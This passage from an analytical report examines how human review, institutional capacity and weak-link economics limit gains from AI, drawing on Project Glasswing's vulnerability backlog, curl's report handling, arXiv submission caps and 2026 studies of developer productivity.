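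Comprehension debt matters when someone has to change the code or find out why it failed. Suppose a developer needs 30 minutes to understand a change when she merges it, but three hours a year later, when she has forgotten the context and other changes depend on it. Skipping the 30 minutes saves time on average if the chance of needing that understanding later is below 30/180, or about 17%. If an AI that explains the code can cut the three hours to one, the threshold rises to 50%. A lot of code is never touched again, so some of this debt is worth taking on. But the calculation assumes that the work can wait while she studies the code. If the payroll program fails on payday, the whole company has to wait, and the fault may involve ten changes that no one understands.

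Most of the evidence that comprehension debt is a real problem comes from what developers write about it. Agarwal's team studied 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, mostly with the help of an AI model, and treated them as arguments rather than facts. Early adopters and companies with products to sell write more than their share of this material, and AI may have written some of it. In the resulting theory, whether agents reduce understanding depends on a development team's expertise and how it organises review.

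Project records provide some evidence that doesn't depend on developers' opinions. When the person who launched an agent is the only one to examine its change, as often happened in the Carnegie Mellon data, at most one person has learned anything from reviewing it, and the records can't show whether that person understood it. Experiments on learning with AI are also relevant, but they study people learning a skill rather than teams maintaining their own systems. A more direct test would be to have developers modify code written months earlier, some by agents and some by people, and compare how long the changes took and how much they broke.

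### Whether AI can explain its own results

The people who worked through the autumn's proofs used AI to understand them. When Moshkovitz needed to know exactly what the new code in the Unique Games proof guaranteed, GPT-6 Astra assembled the answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. Hollom used several AI tools to understand and simplify the Komlós proofs, then wrote the explanation using AI only to proofread, check and draw diagrams. AI probably saved both of them a lot of time, although nobody measured how much. But both were specialists who could tell when an explanation didn't make sense. A newcomer might not notice an error in a clearly written explanation of the same proofs.

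A clear explanation can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how each one worked. On average, people rated their understanding lower after trying. An AI that answers every question fluently could strengthen this illusion, because readers never have to produce the explanation themselves.

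In the most reliable tests, therefore, people use the idea without the AI's help. Hollom tries to explain the motivation for the Komlós proof so thoroughly that a reader could fill in the details without looking at the formal version, and a reader who can do that has understood it. Another test is to change the problem slightly and ask whether the argument still works.

The Komlós proof starts with a cloud of probability centred on zero, inside a box that extends a distance C from zero along every axis. The proof first spreads the cloud over a larger region without moving its centre. It then draws the cloud back in, one step for each arrow, and each step moves the centre by that arrow or its reverse. At the end, the whole cloud is inside the box again, so its centre, which is now the sum of all the arrows, must be too. Someone who understands this should be able to see that the same argument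 doesn't keep the running total inside the box as the arrows are added one by one, because the cloud is sure to be back inside only after the last step. Another AI-assisted proof, by Kintali, shows that no other argument could do so either, because however large the box is, some sequences of arrows force the running total out of it.

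## Decision and action: what happens when institutions receive more than they can handle

A person who has checked and understood an AI output may still be unable to act on it. Suppose an AI finds that a hospital could free eight beds a day by discharging patients before ten in the morning. An analyst confirms the figures and sees why the plan would work, but only the medical director can change the doctors' rota, and he has no time to consider it until next quarter. The plan also needs another pharmacist, whom the hospital can't afford to hire, and the ambulances that take patients home don't start until eleven. Finishing the analysis in an hour instead of a week would not free the beds any sooner.

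### Delays that faster people wouldn't remove

Some delays have little to do with how fast people decide. Estimating how long a process would take if everyone decided instantly helps identify them. For example, a hypothetical drug trial might take 6 months to plan, 12 to recruit patients, 24 to follow them and 10 for a regulator to review. Instant decisions would remove the 16 months of planning and review. The 36 months of recruitment and follow-up would remain, because observing side effects over two years takes two years. The drug would reach patients at most 31% sooner.

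Legal delays are harder to classify. If a law gives the public 60 days to comment on a building plan, an official who could decide in an hour still has to wait. But the law allows 60 days because people need time to read and respond, so the delay partly reflects a human limit. By a similar custom, people who discover a software flaw usually wait 90 days before publishing the details, so that developers can fix it and users can install the fix.

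Software security is a good place to look for human limits because software has few physical delays. Once a developer approves a fix, users around the world can download it within hours.

### From ten thousand flaws to installed patches

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. They used it to find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in important software. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the limit on progress had moved from finding vulnerabilities to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

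After the model flags a possible flaw, a security researcher reproduces it, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The software's maintainers then decide whether they agree. If they do, they write or approve a fix and release it, and each user has to install the new version to be protected.

Most of what the partners find in their own software stays private, but Anthropic publishes counts for the open-source projects it scans itself. The table compares the May figures, some of which Openwall (2026) preserves on a security mailing list, with the November figures on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

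| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23. At that rate of patching, they would need nearly four years to clear the reports outstanding in November, even if no more arrived.

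Even more reports were still waiting to reach maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% of them, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers. About 28,000 others had been neither reviewed nor sent on. Anthropic calls this human triage and review "the rate limiting step".

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much bleaker count, with Anthropic adding nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes from early September to early November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only the 217 entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. The figure of 629 is the better measure of patching because it covers every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows that maintainers have released a fix, whether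 or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck's count of duplicates, which rose from 2 to 1,670 in the same two months, is more useful than its count of fixes. The rise may have occurred because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report the flaw first. Part of the queue may therefore disappear without anyone working through it.

Companies patch their own software much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with it. The comparison with the 97 open-source patches is rough, because the companies chose what to scan and fix. Anthropic's plausible explanation is that the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The companies' developers have paid time and the authority to change the code, though they presumably don't read any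 faster than the volunteers.

Money may help maintainers less than it seems. TNW (2026) reports that in August Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, including patching. If the credits pay for the use of AI models, they will give maintainers more patches to review without giving them more time to do it.

A patch also protects nobody until people install it, and Anthropic's figures don't cover installation. CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, a bulletin from the operator of the Czech academic network, lists 318 fixes that the software company Atlassian released in November 2026 and 204 in Google's Chrome browser. Installing them takes less work than these numbers suggest. Chrome normally updates itself, so most users get all 204 fixes with one restart, and an administrator's work depends more on how many new versions she has to test than on how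 many fixes each contains. A large number of fixes therefore probably slows installation less than it slows review.

### How one small project handled the flood

Curl, a program for transferring data, has billions of installations. Its security team of seven received three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Over several days in October 2026, about ten arrived each day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That is roughly twenty times the earlier rate.

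Many of the early AI-written reports described functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. In February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports. The reports that came later were mostly accurate, which made them slower to handle. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides for a talk, puts the time needed to assess each one at hours to days and adds that better reports take longer. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but may need an afternoon to understand an accurate report about an unusual combination of settings and conclude that it endangers no one.

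At curl, most of the work is deciding whether a flaw matters. Once the team has confirmed a vulnerability, the fix is usually quick, so calling the bottleneck "patching" is misleading.

In November Anthropic's opt-in scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
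| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner correctly found something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only 11% of the cases were vulnerabilities. Part of the difference is because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling a flaw a vulnerability. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still open.

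Curl's users probably lost little from that delay, since they had never run into most of the bugs. But curl is among the most closely examined programs in the world, so a less scrutinised project could have much worse flaws in its queue. Of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, it knows of only 2 that attackers have used. That is weak evidence that the unpatched ones are harmless, because developers have often released a fix by the time they publish a vulnerability.

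Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects the common advice that the team ignore AI-written reports, arguing that this would leave users exposed to real flaws and that some of the developers sell support contracts that oblige them to provide secure releases. The team can't drop minor vulnerabilities either. If it refuses to register a real one in the public catalogue, the person who found it can appeal and another organisation will register it.

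Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). These made up more than 90% of reports in recent years. Each report takes as much work as before, but outsiders can now share it. Attackers can also read the reports, which gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the fix comes out. The team accepted this small loss of security in return for more review capacity.

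### How long an institution can keep up

More reviewers, whether outsiders or new staff, help only until the number of reports catches up with them. Naito has calculated how long that takes. The review load, V × L, grows at a compound rate g, so that each year's increase is larger than the last. Review capacity grows linearly, as when an office hires the same number of people every year. Let s be the capacity divided by the load at the start, and let a be the capacity added each year as a share of the original. If s is greater than 1, load overtakes capacity after t* years, where

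(1 + g)^t* = s(1 + a·t*)

Taking logarithms gives

t* = [ln s + ln(1 + a·t*)] / ln(1 + g)

Since t* appears on both sides of the equation, one has to solve for it by trial and error unless a is zero. A solution always exists because compound growth eventually overtakes any straight line.

If load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity delays overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 2.6 years. Doubling it again adds another 2.6 years but takes twice as many new reviewers. Halving the growth rate from 30% to 15% multiplies the time left before overload by almost 1.9, however long that time is. The table applies the formula to an office whose load starts at a quarter of its capacity and grows by 30% a year.

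| What the office does | Years until load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.3 |
| Doubles its reviewers now | 7.9 |
| Adds 15% of its original staff every year | 8.4 |
| Halves the growth of load to 15% | 9.9 |
| Stops the number of submissions growing, while each takes 10% more work every year | 14.5 |
| Stops all growth in load | Never exceeds it |

Slowing growth in submissions works better here because the office has time to benefit. If its load started at half of capacity, the office would reach capacity after 5.3 years with twice the reviewers and after 5.0 years with half the growth. Slower growth doesn't relieve an office that is already overloaded, which needs more reviewers or fewer submissions.

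The fifth row of the table matters because people adapt to limits. Naito expects applicants who are allowed to file only a few patents to use AI to put more into each one. Applicants adapted in a similar way before generative AI, when the European Patent Office introduced new fees for extra claims in 2008. They filed fewer claims but kept the breadth of protection.

Like the inequality it builds on, the model is uncalibrated. It applies only where anyone can submit, errors can do severe harm, a person or organisation is accountable for them, and no mechanical check can establish correctness. It therefore doesn't cover proofs that Lean can check, or a hospital's own caseload, which doesn't grow just because AI makes submissions easy to produce.

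The assumption of steady compound growth is also open to doubt. Naito cites a finding that researchers who adopted language models produced 24% to 89% more preprints (papers posted before peer review). That is a one-time increase for each researcher, so growth could slow once most have adopted AI. The conclusion also fails if capacity compounds at least as fast as the load, which might happen if AI keeps making reviewers faster.

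### What happened when institutions set limits

ArXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Growth averaged about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% over the last two. Doubling the number of moderators would have been enough to handle more than seven years of growth at the earlier rate, but only about two years at the recent one.

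On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. It received about 42,000 papers that month, a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The cap may still have kept the total below what it would have been otherwise, and one month is a short test. But it was unlikely to reduce submissions much, because a researcher who goes from posting a paper every three months to posting one a month triples her output without reaching the limit. Telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blog, also points out that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper rather than to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. Submissions to STOC also rose despite its per-author limit.

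Patent offices face the same pressure but have less freedom to respond. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Naito notes that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, though one month of data isn't enough to tell how much of it will last. Many of those applications may never reach an examiner, because Japan examines an application only if someone requests it and pays a further fee within three years. That fee limits the examiners' work without stopping anyone from filing. Stricter limits can be challenged in court, as happened after the US patent office adopted a rule in 2007 that restricted applicants to 25 claims unless they did extra work to justify more. The office withdrew the rule in 2009.

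Open-source projects can limit submissions quickly. Ronacher reports that Pi, a coding-agent project, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. Curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. Stenberg suspects that some contributors send long AI-written explanations because they don't understand the changes their agents made.

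### What caps cost

Under arXiv's rule, a researcher who finishes three papers in October has to hold one back until November, however good it is. Rejected papers also count towards the limit (theHigherGeometer, 2026). But Gooding (2026), writing for the security company Socket, reports that the flood of poor submissions was already delaying good papers before the limit.

Whether a cap loses good work overall depends on who submits the most. Suppose 90 people submit one paper each and 10 people submit 11 each. The reviewers receive 200 papers but can handle only 110, so they pick 110 at random. With a cap of two papers per person, they receive exactly 110 and review them all. If half of the occasional submitters' papers are good, the results are:

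| Share of heavy submitters' papers that are good | Good papers reviewed without a cap | Good papers reviewed with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 | 47 |
| 50% | 55 | 55 |
| 80% | 73 | 61 |

The cap helps if heavy submitters' papers are worse than average and hurts if they are better. It is a crude form of the screening that You analysed, using the number of papers each person submits as the signal. The table assumes that heavy submitters choose their two papers at random. If they send their best two, the cap works better, because the people who know the papers best have done some of the selecting.

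A cap can also be unfair. A large research group can spread its papers over several submitters, while someone who works alone can't. Pi's rule is harder on newcomers than curl's limit, which treats first-time and regular contributors alike. Pi's rule closes a stranger's good fix along with the bad ones and leaves the stranger no obvious way to earn trust by contributing code. But overload is also unfair to newcomers, because reviewers with too little time tend to judge work by its author's reputation or employer.

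Naito answers the complaint about delay by arguing that a right to submit isn't a right to immediate review. A patent office could record the filing date at once, which protects the applicant's claim to have been first, and examine the application later. Delaying review works less well when the decision is urgent. Naito accepts that limits on the number of filings would be much harder to justify in courts, because access to a court is a right.

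### Whether institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions determine how fast AI changes the world. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because people have to learn new habits, organisations have to rearrange their work and lawmakers have to change rules. It is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, even if the models improve quickly. They give the example of electricity, where factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned their factories around many small motors.

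Glasswing's open-source results fit this argument well. The model found tens of thousands of suspected flaws within months, and the software's maintainers had patched 629 of them by November.

The best counterargument from 2026 is that some organisations barely have to wait for anyone else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. In the second quarter, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic acknowledges that this overstates the productivity gain. An AI company needs no regulator or volunteer to approve a change to its own research tools. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, the models could improve rapidly even if hospitals and courts adapt slowly. Anthropic also argues that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. If so, an industry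 could change quickly without its slowest firms adapting, because faster competitors could take their business.

This reply is strong for work that one company controls from start to finish, but much weaker where someone outside the company has to agree, such as a patient, a judge or an unpaid maintainer. Even within a single company, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

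Slow institutions also delay harmful uses of AI less than other uses, because attackers don't need anyone's approval. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack, which leaves less time to patch it. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about tools that find flaws, because developers can use them on their own code before attackers do. That advantage lasts only if developers release a fix and users install it before an attacker finds the same flaw.

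## Lost value: how slow human steps hold back the whole

When AI speeds up only one part of a project, the other parts limit how much the whole project gains. In 2026, several large studies of software developers measured how much of this speedup reaches finished products.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If f is the share of the time that this part used to take, and k is how many times faster it becomes, then

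speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a software project takes 100 hours, 30 of which are spent on coding. If AI makes the coding instant, 70 hours remain, and the project is 100/70 = 1.43 times as fast. If AI makes coding five times faster instead, the project takes 76 hours. Making coding instant from there would save another six hours, while cutting the rest of the work by 10% would save seven.

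The calculation assumes that the other steps take as long as before. If the AI's code needs 15 extra hours of review, the project takes 85 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.18. Anthropic applies the law to its own staff in *When AI builds itself*. As the staff produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck, and they now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue.

Amdahl's law also treats the job as fixed. A team that can generate plenty of code with little effort might work differently, for example by building three versions of a feature instead of holding meetings about which one to build. How much it gains depends on how well the extra code can substitute for scarce human effort.

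### Weak links

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another in production. When it is zero, the scarcer input limits output. A taxi firm with ten cars and four drivers can run only four taxis at a time, and an eleventh car adds nothing. When it is high, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, as when a household heats its home with gas instead of electricity. If the elasticity is 1 or above, increasing one input while the other stays fixed can raise output without limit, but if it is below 1, output can rise only up to a ceiling.

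In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production based on weak links. He named it after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Charles Jones later applied similar reasoning to whole economies and to AI. If human and automated tasks are poor substitutes for each other, fully automating some tasks yields only a limited gain.

### From lines of code to finished software

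Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) ran one of the first tests of the weak-link idea in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, across three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take on a whole task and return a pull request.

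The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been similarly active at the same time a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. They went back a year because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, after the first burst of experimenting. A commit is a saved bundle of related code changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for use.

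| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

In round numbers, commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once supervised agents were added and 180% with all three.

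News reports give different figures for the increase in releases. Quartz (2026) gives 20%, while Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, gives 30%. Both figures come from the paper. The 20% is the effect of supervised agents alone, and the 30% adds the effect of autocomplete, which the researchers measured on a different group of developers in 2022. Neither figure includes autonomous agents, whose effect on releases the researchers couldn't isolate. The paper's headline comparison of 180% more commits with 30% more releases is slightly uneven, because only the commits figure includes autonomous agents. Without autonomous agents, commits rose by about 145%, which is still almost five times the increase in releases.

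These are averages of each developer's percentage change, so they overstate the growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. The least active quarter of developers gained the most from supervised agents, with 217% more commits, compared with 62% more for the most active quarter.

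Developers may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, so busy periods could explain some of the 109% increase for supervised agents, but probably not most of it.

The researchers then looked at how much extra software was released and whether people used it. Before agents spread, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month. In April 2026, about 100,000 did. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. New Android apps recovered modestly after a long decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change. But in the three app stores where the researchers could track usage over time, the apps released each month got no more total use in their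 first three months than those from earlier months had.

The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra apps don't serve small groups of users better either. That conclusion is too strong, because the number of apps that find an audience can rise while their share falls. If monthly releases grew from 40,000 to 70,000, for example, the number with at least ten ratings would rise from 8,400 to 9,800. The flat total is better evidence that the extra apps have added little so far, though ratings and downloads only roughly measure how much an app helps its users.

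### What an elasticity of 0.25 implies

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and the human effort that follows it is about 0.25, well below 1. A simplified version of their model shows what this means. Let A be the AI input and H the human input, each measured as a multiple of its level before AI. If the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

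output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Supervised agents raised lines of code by 741%, or 8.4-fold, so A = 8.4. The equal weights are only an illustration.

| AI input | Human input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 8.4 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.21 |
| 8.4 | 2 | 2.51 |

With human input fixed, 8.4 times as much code raises output by 26%, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more. If human input also doubles, output rises to about 2.5 times its original level. Before AI, doubling human input would have raised output by only 21%, but now it doubles output because human effort has become the scarce input.

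The ceiling of 26% depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 would allow output to double, and 0.75 would allow it to rise eightfold. The ceiling also depends on the weights. In the version that best fits the data, each stage of production gives a weight of 75% to the previous stage's output and 25% to new effort, and code passes through five such stages before release. By that formula, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

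Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, raised releases by 10%, close to that ceiling. Supervised agents raised them by 20%. If the model is right, those agents must also have helped with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the middle stages, where supervised agents had larger effects than the model predicted. They expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes on more of the later work.

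The estimate has a narrow basis. The researchers chose the weight and the elasticity to fit five results for autocomplete, and assumed that both were the same at every stage. They also held human effort fixed at the later stages, although a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. They call the model highly stylised and its results suggestive.

### How much of the gap human review explains

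Human review can't easily explain the largest drop in the table. With supervised agents, the gain shrank from 741% for lines of code to 65% for pull requests opened, before anyone else was due to review the work. Developers may have spent time checking the code themselves, but wordy AI code would produce the same pattern. Review by colleagues could explain only part of the later fall from 65% to 20%.

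More direct evidence comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, who used records from an engineering analytics company to study 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made engineers more productive at coding, but software output didn't rise in proportion. For agents, Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that a November version of the paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data up to August 2026.

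This is the best evidence so far that review holds back software output. But if more changes need revision, part of the delay comes from the code rather than the reviewers. Better agents would presumably shorten those reviews even if people worked no faster.

A company can also get around slow reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests its engineers merged. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The company still merged most of the extra work. People reviewed more requests than before, but the company closed most of the gap between requests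 and human reviews by moving review to AI, and the share of requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

The share of code changes that the company later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but many kinds of damage, such as code that is hard to maintain, don't show up in reversals. Output doubled despite slow human review, though it might not have if the company had required a person to review every change.

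### Other explanations for the gap

Some of the extra code may be worth little. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) distinguish three measures of the gain from AI: the speed-up on the tasks people did before, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in value, which lies between the two speed-ups.

Suppose a developer used to spend a 40-hour week on core features. With AI, the same work takes her 32 hours, so the speed-up on her old tasks is 40/32 = 1.25. She uses the other 8 hours to build a dashboard that would have taken 60 hours by hand. Without AI, her new week's work would have taken 100 hours, so the speed-up on her new mix of tasks is 100/40 = 2.5. The value of her work has probably risen by a factor much closer to 1.25 than to 2.5, because she never thought the dashboard was worth 60 hours. Cunningham and Whitfill call tasks like the dashboard "Cadillac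 tasks".

Companies often can't tell how much of their new code is of this kind. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation whose AI-written code grew from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. Its interviewee had no way to value it in pounds.

Weak demand could explain the app-store results. People have limited time for apps, so new ones mostly compete with each other and with existing ones. Users' attention is also a human bottleneck, but developers would not relieve it by reviewing code faster.

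Many projects were also never meant for release. People write code for coursework, for their own use or to try out an agent. The GitHub study reduces this problem by measuring releases only for developers who had published at least one in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool. But those developers also run private experiments, and the restriction leaves out anyone who published software for the first time because AI made it possible.

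Releases are also an awkward measure because one release can contain any amount of work. A team that publishes a new version every month will show no increase in releases, however much it adds to each version. If a developer's commits rise by 109% and her releases by 20%, the average release contains about 1.7 times as many commits as before. Some of the work that seems to be lost between commits and releases may therefore have reached users in larger updates.

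Part of the gap may also close with time. The effect of supervised agents on releases grew gradually over the 30 weeks the researchers followed, as expected if software takes months to finish. Their app-store data cover barely a year of agent use, and new apps take time to find users.

Given these explanations, the elasticity of 0.25 is better read as a measure of how much gains shrink between code and releases, for whatever reason, than of how slow people are. Chen and Stratton's results make it likely that review accounts for part of the shrinkage, but nobody has yet measured how much.

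### Evidence of larger gains

Other evidence suggests that AI has raised output by much more than 20% or 30%. The eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic is the best-known example. In March 2026 the company polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Some of this output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of error a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic had chosen not to spend four years of an engineer's salary on these fixes, so the estimate isn't evidence that they were worth that much.

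Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for research. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with code, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. If the elasticity between coding and other research work is 1, then

gain in research output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.83

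The answer barely changes for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster will move their time to the other work. If they still produce eight times as much code in the little time left for it, they must be coding extremely fast, and the time they have freed raises their output elsewhere. Human input can double in the earlier table because someone who used to spend half her week coding can now spend nearly the whole week on other work.

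Kwa also infers that the elasticity is at least 0.5, twice the estimate from GitHub. If it were 0.3, AI would have to make coding about 114 times faster per hour, and Anthropic's researchers would be spending only 3.5% of their time on coding, which Kwa finds implausible. Kwa's estimate concerns how a researcher divides her time, while the GitHub estimate concerns stages of software production, but they still lead to very different expectations about how much writing more code can achieve.

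The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. On GitHub, supervised agents increased lines of code 8.4-fold, almost the same increase as at Anthropic. By Kwa's formula, those developers' output should have risen about 2.9-fold, but their releases rose only 1.2-fold. If the increase in commits is used instead, the formula gives about 1.4-fold. Anthropic's engineers may well write more useful code than the average GitHub developer, but line counts don't measure usefulness.

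Kwa takes some of this into account. METR's early trial gives a rough estimate that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines of code for the same job. If that is right, the gain falls to about twofold. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the modelling and the conclusion. Anthropic said in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa's estimate and Anthropic's statement could both be right, because AI research also depends on computing power. In one formula Kwa cites, a 2.83-fold gain in researchers' output speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.77.

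OpenAI's engineers show a similar trend. Epoch AI, a research group, had AI models estimate how long a skilled engineer would have needed, without AI, for each pull request merged into OpenAI's public Codex project. By these estimates, 41 core contributors in the second quarter of 2026 had more work merged on 8% of their working days than one person could have done without AI in 24 hours. A year earlier the share was 2%, though that was only about two days out of 101. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have chosen to build less.

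A more cautious estimate comes from the company with the doubling target. Researchers compared developers there who used AI with colleagues who didn't in the same months, and estimate that AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by about 1.5. The figure would be 2.1 if AI also caused the rest of the company's growth, which came to all developers at once. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects begun since 2022, but the 12% gain in older projects could have been due to chance. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller requests. But the researchers couldn't measure the value of the added code, and they regard the company as close to a best case.

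### METR's trials and survey

Trials that randomly allow or forbid AI avoid many of these problems, but they have become hard to run. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 47 of them new, and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

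The trial broke down because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

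Losing the people and tasks that benefited most from AI would make it look less useful than it was, so METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger. Developers' reluctance to give up AI is weak evidence that it helps them, because the developers in the first trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down.

METR then surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. One would expect this gap if people use AI partly for tasks like the dashboard.

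Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such estimates have been, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven people whose answers to at least two questions put the gain in value at tenfold or more. It could see public results for two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

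### What economy-wide figures can show

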